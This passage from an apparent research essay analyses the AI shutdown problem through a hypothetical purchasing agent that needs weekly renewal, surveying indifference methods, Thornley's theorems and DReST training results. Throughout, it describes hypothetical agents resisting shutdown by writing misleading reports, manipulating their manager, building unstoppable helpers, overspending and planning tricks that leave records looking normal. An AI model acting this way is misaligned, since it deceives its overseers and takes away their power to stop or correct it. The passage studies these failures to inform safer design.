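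A renewal requirement prevents part of the harm. An indifferent agent would make no effort to repair a broken stop button, so it would keep running and nobody could stop it. An agent that needs renewal stops if the renewal channel breaks. But the helper does not need renewal unless someone has arranged for it to. The company could attach the requirement to something both programs use, such as the account that places orders, so that the account's permission also expired on Friday, but this would not restrict a helper with its own account.

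It is not obvious what designers should ask for instead. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, offers another way to balance the two goals. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent prepares for either instruction but disregards its own influence on which one it receives. For renewal, it would choose the action with the highest value of

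E[U_N | do(granted); a] + E[U_S | do(not granted); a].

The word "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the decision from outside, so the decision gives no evidence about the agent's luck and does not depend on what the agent did. With a tidy stop valued at zero, the method gives the following values in the examples above.

| Choice | With utility indifference | With causal indifference |
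|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision alone, or write the misleading report | 100 or 90 | 100 or 90 |
| Write handover notes, or skip them | 98 or 100 | 98 or 70 |
| Build a stoppable helper, or an unstoppable one | 99 or 100 | 99 or −900 |
| Always apply, or apply only after good news | 5 or 10 | 5 or 5 |

Causal indifference keeps the agent from writing the report and gives it reasons to prepare for stopping and to keep its helper under control.

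### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman combines the later correction with the penalty for being unprepared, and presents the result as a safety layer for any agent that maximises utility. In the car factory, an agent with the later correction never lobbied, however much lobbying power it had. Holtman claims that the full design meets all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set, which are the conditions of the shutdown problem plus a requirement that the agent build only systems that also shut down.

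Soares and colleagues showed that their formula fails the requirement about other systems. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function. In Holtman's model, the function is stored in the world, where the agent could rewrite it. The correction subtracts the value of stopping well, so an agent that rewrote itself to stop badly would expect to achieve less than the amount subtracted. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep its shutdown behaviour as long as the button might be pressed.

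The claim is weaker for separate systems that the agent builds. With the penalty, the simulated agent had to choose between two designs for a second assembly line that cost the same, and it built the one it could stop. But it would have no reason to prefer that design if the second line made only engines, because the shutdown goal counted finished cars. For cases like this, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, since their plans may change.

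The proofs also assume that the agent can always protect its reward function without giving anything up. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, it took an offer of about 5,000 cars before the agent accepted. Holtman warns, though, that too large a penalty would lead an agent to guard against even remote dangers such as meteorites. Holtman acknowledges a later finding that an agent can meet every requirement and still lobby for other reasons.

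Critics object that the proofs assume engineers can pick out the right event in an advanced agent's picture of the world, which nobody knows how to do. An agent that receives only a signal may not distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. The reply is that engineers routinely make existing systems respond reliably to simple signals, and that a proof with stated conditions does not promise perfect safety. The choice of event also matters for renewal, because a correction tied to Friday's decision would leave the purchasing agent with its old incentive to stop the manager from unplugging the server on Tuesday. In September 2026, Clark still described stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

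### A manager who approves for the wrong reasons

Even a perfectly indifferent agent may have a badly informed overseer. Carey and Everitt accept that both kinds of indifference remove the agent's incentive to control the instruction it receives. But an agent can distort the instruction unintentionally, as a side effect of something else it benefits from doing.

They give the example of an operator who is equally likely to want the system shut down or left running. If the system leaves the operator alone, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. If it manipulates them, they may not ask even when they want it. The manipulation also helps the system with its ordinary task, so an indifferent system manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The operator's average utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. Utility indifference and causal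 indifference both lead to this result.

Writing the misleading report would have meant filling 10 fewer orders, so indifference was enough to deter the purchasing agent. But suppose a flattering report also persuaded the manager to give the agent a larger budget, which would let it fill 5 more orders next week. The report would then be worth 105 to the agent, compared with 100 for leaving the manager alone. The agent would write the report to get the budget, and the manager, reassured about the late deliveries, would renew an agent they should have refused. The agent would also have no reason to volunteer bad news if doing so took time from its orders.

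Carey and Everitt's proof that indifference produces the behaviour they want therefore assumes that an indifferent agent leaves its overseer vigilant. Under their definition, an overseer can stop the agent more often than necessary and still be vigilant. A renewal requirement therefore makes vigilance easier for a manager who knows too little, because a manager who has no information and does nothing on Friday still counts as vigilant. The requirement does not help a manager who has been given false information and acts on it.

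Their own solution is to have the agent maximise its reward under three constraints: it must obey, keep the overseer vigilant, and ensure that people can always shut it down without harm. They concede that applying these constraints directly would require knowing what the overseer truly values, and that designers who knew this could build an agent to pursue those values instead. They suggest but do not test approximations, such as having other AI systems debate the agent's plans.

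### Rewarding an agent for accepting refusal

A more recent proposal gives the agent the power to refuse correction and then rewards it for not using that power. In Hudson's *corrigibility transformation*, the agent also chooses with every action whether to reject any shutdown or change of goal, as if by ticking a box. Ticking the box takes no effort, so the agent has no reason to put effort into other ways to avoid correction, such as unplugging the off switch. Whether or not it ticks the box, its reward for an action is what it predicts it would achieve with the box ticked, plus a small bonus if it leaves the box unticked. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it loses nothing if a shutdown follows.

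With the box ticked, the purchasing agent would run next week whatever the manager decided, so it would predict 100 orders if it left the decision alone and 90 if it wrote the report. With a bonus of 1, its best choice is to leave the decision alone and the box unticked, for a total of 101. Arranging to be renewed only after good luck would not help it either, because the prediction covers weeks with and without cheap oak, so the agent expects 5 from the oak in any case.

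Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives an agent no incentive to avoid correction. The agent also performs as well as before until a correction arrives, provided that the world does not respond differently to it because of its new goal. In an extension that covers systems the agent creates, the agent can reject corrections on behalf of all of them, and it loses reward for creating any that lack the same property. The extension requires designers to know which actions create such systems.

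Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent heading for a target could disable two tiles that might shut it down, one with a proper signal and the other with an improper one. Agents trained with the transformation usually disabled only the improper tile. Agents trained in other ways, including with extra reward for being shut down, almost never did this. In the second, an agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision received a new goal of picking only ripe fruit. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting the new goal also worked well. Hudson has not tested the method on language models.

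Some of the earlier problems remain. The agent still has no reason to avoid preventing correction if it can do so without hindering its goal. It plans as if it will keep running, so it has no more reason than before to write handover notes. Hudson says that the method ensures only obedience, and that any motivation to keep the overseer informed has to come from the original goal.

Renewal adds its own difficulty, because the purchasing agent predicts 100 orders only if it believes that ticking the box would keep it running. If it learned that the server would stop it on Friday regardless, its prediction would depend on the manager again, and the misleading report would be worth 72 against 60. But if the box did work, the agent could run past Friday without permission, which the renewal requirement was meant to prevent.

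## What the shutdown theorems imply, and agents with no preference about how long they run

Under utility indifference, designers keep the value of stopping equal to the value of running. Thornley asks more generally which preferences lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button, and answers with three theorems that also cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. Each theorem shows what an agent that meets its conditions will do. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one condition, and one way to do so is to have no preference about how long it runs.

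### Leaving, preventing and causing

The theorems begin with what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes a press is least likely if it tries to prevent one and most likely if it tries to cause one. If the button is pressed, the agent stops at once. Otherwise, it keeps running. The options change only the chance of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering at this stage.

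Thornley wrote only about buttons, but we can again replace "a press" with "no grant", which gives the purchasing agent the same three options. In the earlier figures, its chance of not being renewed was 40 per cent if it left the manager alone, 20 per cent if it wrote the misleading report, and 60 per cent if it ordered the wrong timber.

The translation works only if the server automatically prompts the manager for a decision. If the agent had to apply for renewal itself, it could not leave the decision alone, because applying would mean trying to win renewal and not applying would make a lapse certain.

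### From preferences to interference

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers running to stopping will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers stopping will reliably try to cause a press. In the proof, the agent looks one step ahead and sees each option as a gamble between running and stopping. If it doesn't mind interfering as such, the gambles differ only in their odds, so it picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

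This result would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and stopping, but the Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. The theorem assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one outcome makes it prefer that one.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It could discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. If it were indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with one, it would have to prefer a long run with two facts to that same short run. Likewise, a purchasing agent that was indifferent between stopping this Friday and stopping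 next Friday would no longer be indifferent once one more order came in.

The Third Theorem drops the assumption that interfering costs nothing, and assumes instead that the agent is at least slightly patient. Suppose the purchasing agent would normally fill 100 orders this week and 100 next week. It is patient enough to give up 10 orders this week for 20 extra next week, and to turn down 10 extra this week if that would lose it 20 next week. It therefore ranks these three plans from best to worst:

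- 90 orders this week and 120 next week
- 100 orders this week and 100 next week
- 110 orders this week and 80 next week

In a fourth outcome, the agent fills 100 orders this week and stops on Friday. If the agent likes this no more than the middle plan, it must like it less than the top one, so it would give up 10 orders this week to keep running and fill 120 the next. If it likes the fourth outcome more than the middle plan, it must also prefer it to the bottom one, so it would give up 10 orders this week to stop. Completeness guarantees that one of these cases applies. Either way, the agent would give up orders to influence whether it keeps running.

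The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown, just as a higher discount factor made each renewal worth more. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would forgo all 50 to prevent a shutdown. But patience makes agents useful. Thornley expects that an agent with no patience, one that considered only its next action, would seem to be "flailing wildly".

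An agent that cares only about the current term is a compromise, because it can be patient within the term without being patient beyond it. The theorem gives it no reason to sacrifice anything for renewal, but it might still make sacrifices on Monday to avoid being switched off on Wednesday in the same term.

### Whether the default matters

Thornley's conditions mostly describe how an agent compares outcomes, so they apply equally to a shutdown button and a renewal decision. The last column of the table below lists the differences.

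| Condition | Used in theorem | Plain meaning | Effect of requiring renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | 1, 2, 3 | A preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is on offer | None |
| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | An agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C | None |
| Backward induction | 1 | The agent predicts what will follow each action and chooses accordingly | None, though a known date makes prediction easier |
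| Indifference to attempted manipulation | 1 | The agent does not mind having tried to influence the decision | Harder to break safely |
| Indifference to equal swaps | 1 | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference | None |
| Better chances | 1 | The agent prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers | None |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | The agent prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent | None |
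| Pareto indifference | 3 | Only its success at each step and the time it stops matter to the agent | The agent must treat a refusal and a lapse on the same day alike |
| Patience | 3 | The agent will give up some success now for more later | Terms give designers a natural place to end it |

The most obvious condition to break is indifference to manipulation, which could be done by training the agent to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that this can give real assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and still build a decoy button. Or its dislike might be strong enough to outweigh every temptation in training but too weak to outweigh a bigger one later. Patience makes both problems worse, since a patient agent will accept a loss now, whether from searching for new methods or from doing something it mildly dislikes, for the sake of later gains.

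Renewal also makes the dislike harder to define. An agent can avoid influencing a stop button by ignoring it, but its good work is supposed to influence whether it is renewed. A commenter on the online essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI that makes money for its owner by getting the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The commenter could not say whether the AI would be earning money legitimately or bribing its owner to keep it running. The same doubt arises whenever the purchasing agent does the manager a favour.

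The theorems show that an agent will leave the shutdown decision alone only if it breaks at least one of their conditions, not that every capable agent will interfere. Developers can therefore be no more confident that an agent will leave the decision alone than they are that it breaks a condition. Even that may not be enough, because an agent with inconsistent preferences could still interfere. For each condition, Thornley asked whether developers could train a useful agent to break it and whether doing so would keep the agent under control. On a first look, the answer to both questions was not clearly yes for any condition. Utility indifference breaks option set independence, but it has the drawbacks that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley's later work focuses on completeness.

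### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Suppose one of the furniture maker's customers cannot choose between an oak table and a walnut desk. If the customer is indifferent, a £5 discount on the table will make them prefer it. But the customer might prefer the discounted table to the same table at full price and still be unable to choose between the discounted table and the desk. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*. Utility numbers can't represent it, because the desk would need the same number as the table at both prices, while the discounted table would need a higher number than the full-price one.

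*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving agents gaps of this kind about how long they run. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an agent's run, and its length is the time until the agent is shut down. Under the proposal, called *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), an agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

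Granting a renewal makes the purchasing agent's trajectory a week longer. With POST, the agent would rather fill 100 orders than 90 if it stops this Friday, and 200 rather than 190 if it stops next Friday. But it has no preference between stopping this Friday with 90 orders filled and stopping next Friday with 200, and it would still have none if the 200 were 300. The way the run ends doesn't change this, because a shutdown button press, a refused renewal and a lapse on the same day all give trajectories of the same length.

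In this research, having no preference means choosing at random. This doesn't imply that the agent would resist a refusal half the time, because a competent agent can never be certain which Friday will be its last. Whatever it does, each length has some chance of happening, so it is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that, under some further conditions, an agent with POST is also *neutral* when it faces such gambles. If one option is better at some length and at least as good at every other, a neutral agent takes it, no matter how the options affect the chance of each length.

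If the purchasing agent is still running next week, it will fill 10 fewer orders that week because of the report. Suppose it fills 100 orders this week and would stop next Friday at the latest.

| Option | Total if it stops this Friday | Total if it stops next Friday | Chance of a grant | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision alone | 100 | 200 | 60% | 160 |
| Write the misleading report | 100 | 190 | 80% | 172 |

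An agent that maximises expected orders compares 160 with 172 and writes the report. A neutral agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares the totals at each length. The options are equal if it stops this Friday, and leaving the decision alone is 10 orders better if it stops next Friday, so it leaves the decision alone. Unlike utility indifference, this does not depend on a correction that must be updated as events change. If a large contract added 50 orders to next week, both totals for next Friday would rise by 50 and the agent would make the same choice.

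A neutral agent also takes into account that it might stop. The indifferent agent never wrote handover notes, because it planned as if the manager were sure to renew it. For a neutral agent, writing the notes avoids a loss of 30 orders if it stops this Friday, but means 2 fewer orders if it stops next Friday. Neutrality does not determine which matters more, so the designers can decide how the agent should weigh the two run lengths.

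However, neutrality still allows an agent to influence the renewal decision if doing so loses it no orders overall. The flattering report that also won a larger budget would let the agent fill 205 orders by next Friday instead of 200, so a neutral agent would write it, as the indifferent agent did. A neutral agent also would not give up an order to remind a forgetful manager that a decision was due.

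The same gap affects any helpers the agent creates. In the discussion below *Towards shutdownable agents*, one reply concedes that an agent with POST would create other agents if doing so looked good enough at every length. The reply adds that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that watches its agents closely, but a quick, simple helper program would not be a copy and would take little effort to build.

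### Training agents to choose at random

To train agents to have POST, Thornley and colleagues introduced a reward called DReST, short for *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*. The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it. Its reward for each run is its score divided by the best possible score for the length it chose, reduced by a discount that grows each time it repeats a length. An agent that always chose the longer run would therefore lose reward. Since the runs look alike, the agent cannot deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to pick one at random and then do as well as it can.

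The first experiments used very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues moved on to agents controlled by neural networks, which collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. Two scores measure the results. The *neutrality score* measures how random the agent's choice of length is. With two lengths, it equals

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the chance of choosing the longer one. An even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The *usefulness score* is the average fraction that the agent achieves of the best score for its chosen length.

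On new grids, conventionally trained agents scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness under both algorithms. The gain in usefulness was surprising. The conventional agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from learning habits that suited only those grids.

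The researchers also trained language models. After finding that the order of the answer options had partly driven their first results, they repeated those experiments with four larger, though still fairly small, models. The figures here are from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*. Each training prompt described a task and let the model choose when it would be shut down and how well it would work. In one, an analysis for an economist could score 5 or 3 if the model ran for 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it ran for 100,000. DReST rewarded the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoiding the other two. On kinds of task not in the training set, the models trained with DReST scored at least 0.99 for usefulness and between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for neutrality after conventional training.

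A harder test was whether the models would give something up to change their chances of shutdown, a choice they had not been trained on. In one prompt, a model summarising a legal case had a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a summary that scored 3, and a 35 per cent chance of being shut down late, with one that scored 9. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent but reduced the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would decline it because it lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late. The purchasing agent faces much the same choice with its report.

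The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models paid to change their chances, in the main test and in a follow-up where paying raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, conventional training | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
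| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowered the rate in every case. More random answers alone would have pushed the rates towards 50 per cent but not past it, yet two models fell below 50 per cent in the small-gain test. The trained models also still changed their chances at least about 95 per cent of the time when doing so raised the score at one length and lowered it at neither, and neutrality permits such changes.

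But these models still paid in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers to the main test, whereas a neutral model would never have paid. The choices were also hypothetical, since nothing the models wrote affected how long they ran. The experiments show that training on one kind of choice can shift behaviour in a related kind, but not yet that it can stop an agent from trying to influence a real renewal decision.

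Renewal would suit this kind of training. *Towards shutdownable agents* recommends giving agents visible ways to affect how long they run, such as asking for more time, and requesting renewal is one such way. Because terms end on known dates, a trainer could easily see how long an agent had chosen to run.

### Trading bad weeks for good ones

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* agrees that the behaviour people want from an agent with a shutdown button requires incomplete preferences, but warns that such preferences tend to become complete, a process called *trammelling*. Suppose an agent prefers a good run to a poor one and has no preference between being stopped and either kind of run. It could commit to causing the button to be pressed in some of the cases where its run would be poor, and to preventing a press in an equal number of cases where its run would be good. A press would be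 as likely as before, but more of the uninterrupted runs would be good.

The purchasing agent could do this with renewals. Take the earlier customer who is equally likely, on Wednesday, to place a large order or cancel one, making next week worth 150 orders or 50. The manager would renew the agent 60 per cent of the time in either case, so the agent can expect 100 orders after a grant. On Monday it could commit itself to writing the misleading report if the order comes in, and to buying the wrong timber if the customer cancels. The chance of a grant would be 80 per cent after good news and 40 per cent after bad, which still averages 60 per cent. Even though each trick loses it 10 orders, the agent could now expect

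(0.8 × 140 + 0.4 × 40) / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 107 orders after a grant.

Refusals would be no more common than before, so the manager's records would look normal. A reader of the essay asked why this matters if the overall chance of refusal stays the same. The answer was that people want to choose when the agent stops. This plan would sometimes reverse the manager's decision about whether to renew an agent, in either direction.

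Thornley replied below the essay that trammelling can turn a lack of preference into a preference but cannot overturn an existing preference. An agent of the proposed kind already prefers leaving the button alone to any interference that would leave it worse off if it runs for one length of time and no better off if it runs for another. To end up interfering, it would have to treat some length as impossible and later as possible again, which a competent agent would not do.

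That reply is convincing for a purchasing agent that makes a new decision on Wednesday. Once the large order has come in, writing the report would reduce next week's orders from 150 to 140 and gain nothing if the agent stopped this Friday, so a neutral agent would not write it. On Monday, though, the agent compares 107 orders under the plan with 100 without it, and the plan loses no orders if the agent stops this Friday. A neutral agent that could bind itself to the plan would therefore adopt it. Thornley holds that agents with incomplete preferences must be able to make plans and stick to them, since otherwise other people could exploit them through a series of trades. That ability might also let the agent carry out a plan like this one. Both sides of the exchange were fairly optimistic that designers could overcome the problem, but neither offered a worked-out solution for this case.

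### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly for the same reason that they are safe. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This person makes the mistake of ignoring how paying affects the chance of jail, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the length of its run.

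In Thorstad's example, an agent on a grid has two steps to collect coins but can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained with DReST presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would lead to a thousand coins. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but argues that scoring the total number of coins would reward a preference for longer runs, which DReST is meant to remove. Whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense remains to be tested.

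A renewal requirement removes part of this drawback. In the grid, only the agent can extend its run, so an agent that doesn't care how long it runs wastes the opportunity. Under a renewal requirement, the manager decides, and can extend a useful agent's run whether or not the agent cares.

Neutrality makes another drawback worse, because it removes the agent's reason to behave well for the sake of renewal along with its reason to deceive. Suppose the purchasing agent could fill 5 extra orders this week by exceeding its spending limit, which would reduce its chance of renewal from 60 to 5 per cent. An ordinary agent would obey the limit, because it expects 160 orders over the two weeks if it obeys and 105 + 0.05 × 100 = 110 if it doesn't. A neutral agent would exceed the limit, because doing so would fill 5 more orders whether it ran for one week or two. The manager could still refuse to renew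 it, and the engineers could then change its goal so that overspending counted against it. That remedy is reasonable for an overspent budget, but not for irreversible harm.

### From the theorems to catastrophe

The shutdown problem matters in debates about whether AI could destroy humanity because it answers the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous system. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems cannot support that answer without further assumptions. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, and a request can change what an agent prefers, as in Thorstad's example of the dog. An argument for catastrophe would have to assume that the agent cares so little about people that it would go ahead even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues only for the much weaker claim that agents may not always do what people want.

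Thorstad is right about the gap, but Thornley presents the theorems mainly as a guide for designers. They can serve that purpose without predicting a catastrophe. The gap also matters less for a furniture maker, which only needs to know whether its agent would try to sway the manager.

The theorems also don't establish how likely training is to produce an agent that prefers to keep running. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address this question by assuming that training fixes what an agent does only in the situations it encounters there, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with that behaviour. They construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown, provided that the agent cares enough about the future. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes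 will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never encountered one.

By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent that accepted refusals throughout its training would probably accept one from a new manager. We can be less confident about how it would act in a situation unlike anything in its training, such as its first chance to forge a grant.

### Agents that want to stop

The First Theorem implies that an agent that meets its conditions and prefers stopping to running will try to bring about its own shutdown. Some researchers propose using this preference. In one version of Conitzer's proposal, the makers promise to shut the AI down if it does a reasonable job. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also suggest giving an AI access to its shutdown button in exchange for completed tasks. The agent then works in order to be shut down, and if it is more capable than expected,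 it can shut itself down without doing the work.

A renewal requirement undermines this bargain, because the agent can get what it wants by waiting. A purchasing agent that wanted above all to stop would have no reason to fill orders when it could sit idle until Friday. Doing nothing would even help it stop, since a disappointed manager would be less likely to renew it.

The bargain works only if the agent can't stop until it has done its work. The manager could renew it every Friday until it had filled 100 orders, then let its term lapse. But if the manager fell ill before then, the term would lapse early and the agent would stop without having done the work. The agent would therefore gain by making the manager unreachable, which a renewal requirement gives an ordinary agent reason to avoid. The company could prevent this by having the server keep the agent running until the work was done,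 but running would then be the default again.

If the agent wanted to stop as soon as possible, the company could keep Friday's expiry and offer to stop it on Wednesday if it had filled its orders by then. The agent's only reward would be stopping two days early, so with a shorter term the company could offer less.

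## When caring about the renewal decision does no harm

People work to keep their jobs, and employers generally want them to. Similarly, if the purchasing agent can win renewal only by purchasing well, the furniture maker benefits when the agent cares about Friday's decision. Caring about the decision can also be harmless when the agent is unsure what the company wants and treats the manager's decision as information about that.

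### Earning renewal

Thornley says that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early stop by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent may give something up to make a button press less likely, but they similarly remarked that some such actions are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a program it builds will accept correction, which might lead its programmers to trust it more.

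The calculation behind the incentive treats innocent and harmful actions alike. Suppose the purchasing agent can raise its chance of renewal from 60 to 80 per cent in two ways. Checking deliveries more carefully would reduce next week's orders from 100 to 92. Writing a misleading report, quicker to write than the one in the earlier example, would reduce them to 95. The agent expects 0.8 × 92 = 73.6 orders if it checks deliveries more carefully, 0.8 × 95 = 76 if it writes the report, and 60 if it does neither. So if the manager never catches misleading reports, the agent writes one.

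Suppose the manager has a chance d of catching the deception and always refuses renewal when that happens. The report is then worth 76(1 − d), which is less than 73.6 once d exceeds about 3 per cent, so even a fairly weak audit would make honest work the better choice. The required detection rate is this low only because the two options are worth nearly the same.

| Change to the example | Detection rate above which honest work is better |
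|---|---|
| No change | 3% |
| The report loses the agent no orders | 8% |
| Better work raises the chance of a grant only to 70 per cent | 15% |
| The report raises the chance of a grant to 95 per cent | 18% |

A manager who cannot recognise good work needs better audits. If careful checking raised the chance of renewal to only 65 per cent, the agent would expect 59.8 orders from checking carefully and would not do it, even if it could not deceive anyone.

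As agents become more capable, deception may take them less effort and be easier to hide, which would raise the detection rate the manager needs and lower the rate the manager achieves. But good work may also become easier for them. Careful checking would be worth 78.4 if it lost the agent only 2 orders, which is more than the report is worth even when nobody catches it. Whether a more capable agent earns its renewals depends on which of these changes is larger.

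Repeated renewals favour honesty in this example. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every week and has a discount factor of 0.95. If we count orders in tens as before, running is worth 9.2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 38.3, if the agent works honestly and 39.6 if it deceives without being caught. A detection rate of about 1 per cent a week is now enough to make honesty better, because an agent that is caught loses all its later weeks. The value of those weeks gives the agent more reason to avoid the risk of a scandal, as well as more reason to seek renewal.

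### Politicians who need re-election

Some conduct is neither good work nor deception. Elections provide the best-studied examples, since an elected official's authority runs out unless voters renew it.

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models an official who chooses between two actions. The popular action is the one voters think is more likely to be right, but only the official knows which is right. Some officials share the voters' aims, but voters cannot tell which. Every official wants to take their own preferred action and to stay in office.

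The prospect of re-election can lead officials whose aims differ from the public's to act in the public interest, and elections let voters remove them. But it can also lead officials to *pander*, or take the popular action when they know it is wrong. If officials want office enough and voters learn nothing about the action's results before they vote, every official panders. Officials who care less about office follow their own judgement, so elections can then help voters remove those whose aims differ from the public's.

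The purchasing agent could face the same choice. Suppose the manager believes in buying timber in bulk and will refuse renewal if the agent does anything else. The agent can see that prices are about to fall, and that buying small amounts would let it fill 20 more orders this week. It buys in bulk anyway, giving up those 20 orders to keep the 100 it could fill next week if renewed. The agent has told no lies, but the company has lost the benefit of what the agent knew.

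Better feedback can correct this. Let f be the chance that the manager learns before Friday which choice was right and decides on that basis. Buying small amounts is worth 20 + 100f, and buying in bulk is worth 100(1 − f), so the agent follows its own judgement when f exceeds 40 per cent. Maskin and Tirole similarly find that officials who badly want office always choose the right action if feedback is likely enough.

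They also find that an official who needs re-election is less likely to make the effort to find out which action is best. They would therefore leave highly technical decisions to officials who do not face election, such as appointed judges. For the furniture maker, this is a reason not to let renewal depend on whether the manager agrees with each technical choice.

Officials can also pander by granting favours. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole describe an official who spends public money on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. The prospect of re-election makes the deficit larger if voters cannot see how the spending affects it. It may make the official more careful if voters can see the effect but do not know how inclined the official is to spend. A purchasing agent might similarly win over department heads by buying them expensive materials,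 and would have less reason to do so if the manager saw the total bill.

Another remedy is to make office less valuable. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a politician with less to gain from re-election behaves more truthfully, so voters can better recognise politicians whose aims differ from theirs. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off. A company could likewise cap the number of times it renews an agent. The agent would have less reason to please the manager, but in its last term the prospect of renewal would no longer give it a reason to behave well.

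### Evidence from governors, mayors and judges

In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) compared US governors who could run again with those barred by a term limit. Between 1950 and 1986, taxes and spending per person were higher under Democratic governors who could not run again than under those who could. But when Besley and Case later added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared.

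Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, offer an explanation. In the earlier years, most term-limited governors came from states that allowed only one consecutive term. Nearly a third of states then moved from one term to two, so more of the governors facing a limit had already won re-election. Voters had removed some less competent governors, which made up for the weaker incentive of those who remained.

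To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues first compared governors in the same term who could run again with those who could not. Any difference should reflect the wish for re-election. They then compared first-term and second-term governors with the same prospects of running again, where any difference should reflect competence. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again and under those who had already won re-election. The two effects were similar in size.

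This is fairly good evidence that renewable authority can both improve conduct and select better people. Alt and colleagues also cite a study of Brazilian mayors, which found less corruption among those who could run again. But voters can observe growth and taxes, so better results on these measures do not show how renewal affects work that voters cannot see. Another study they cite found that judges in competitive partisan elections gave harsher sentences than judges in elections where voters only decide whether to keep them. The difference came mainly from the judges' incentives, and harsher sentences are not necessarily better.

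Electoral incentives can influence policy beyond the issues that decide most votes. List and Sturm studied governors' environmental policies from 1960 to 2000 and found that electoral incentives strongly affected them, although the environment is a secondary issue for most voters. An agent that needs renewal might likewise adjust even minor parts of its work to please whoever has a say in the renewal decision.

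### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

In Alt and colleagues' model, politicians find effort unpleasant, whereas Maskin and Tirole's officials want to achieve something themselves. Like those officials, the purchasing agent already has a goal, which is to fill orders, so it would work without the threat of being refused renewal. Renewal improves its conduct only where its goal differs from the company's, as when the agent gained a reason to respect its spending limit.

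Journalists, courts and political opponents also watch a governor. The purchasing agent may have to persuade only one manager, whom it can study for months and who may rely on it for most of the relevant information. And governors are about as capable as the people who watch them, so we cannot infer from their record how well the threat of removal would restrain a much more capable agent.

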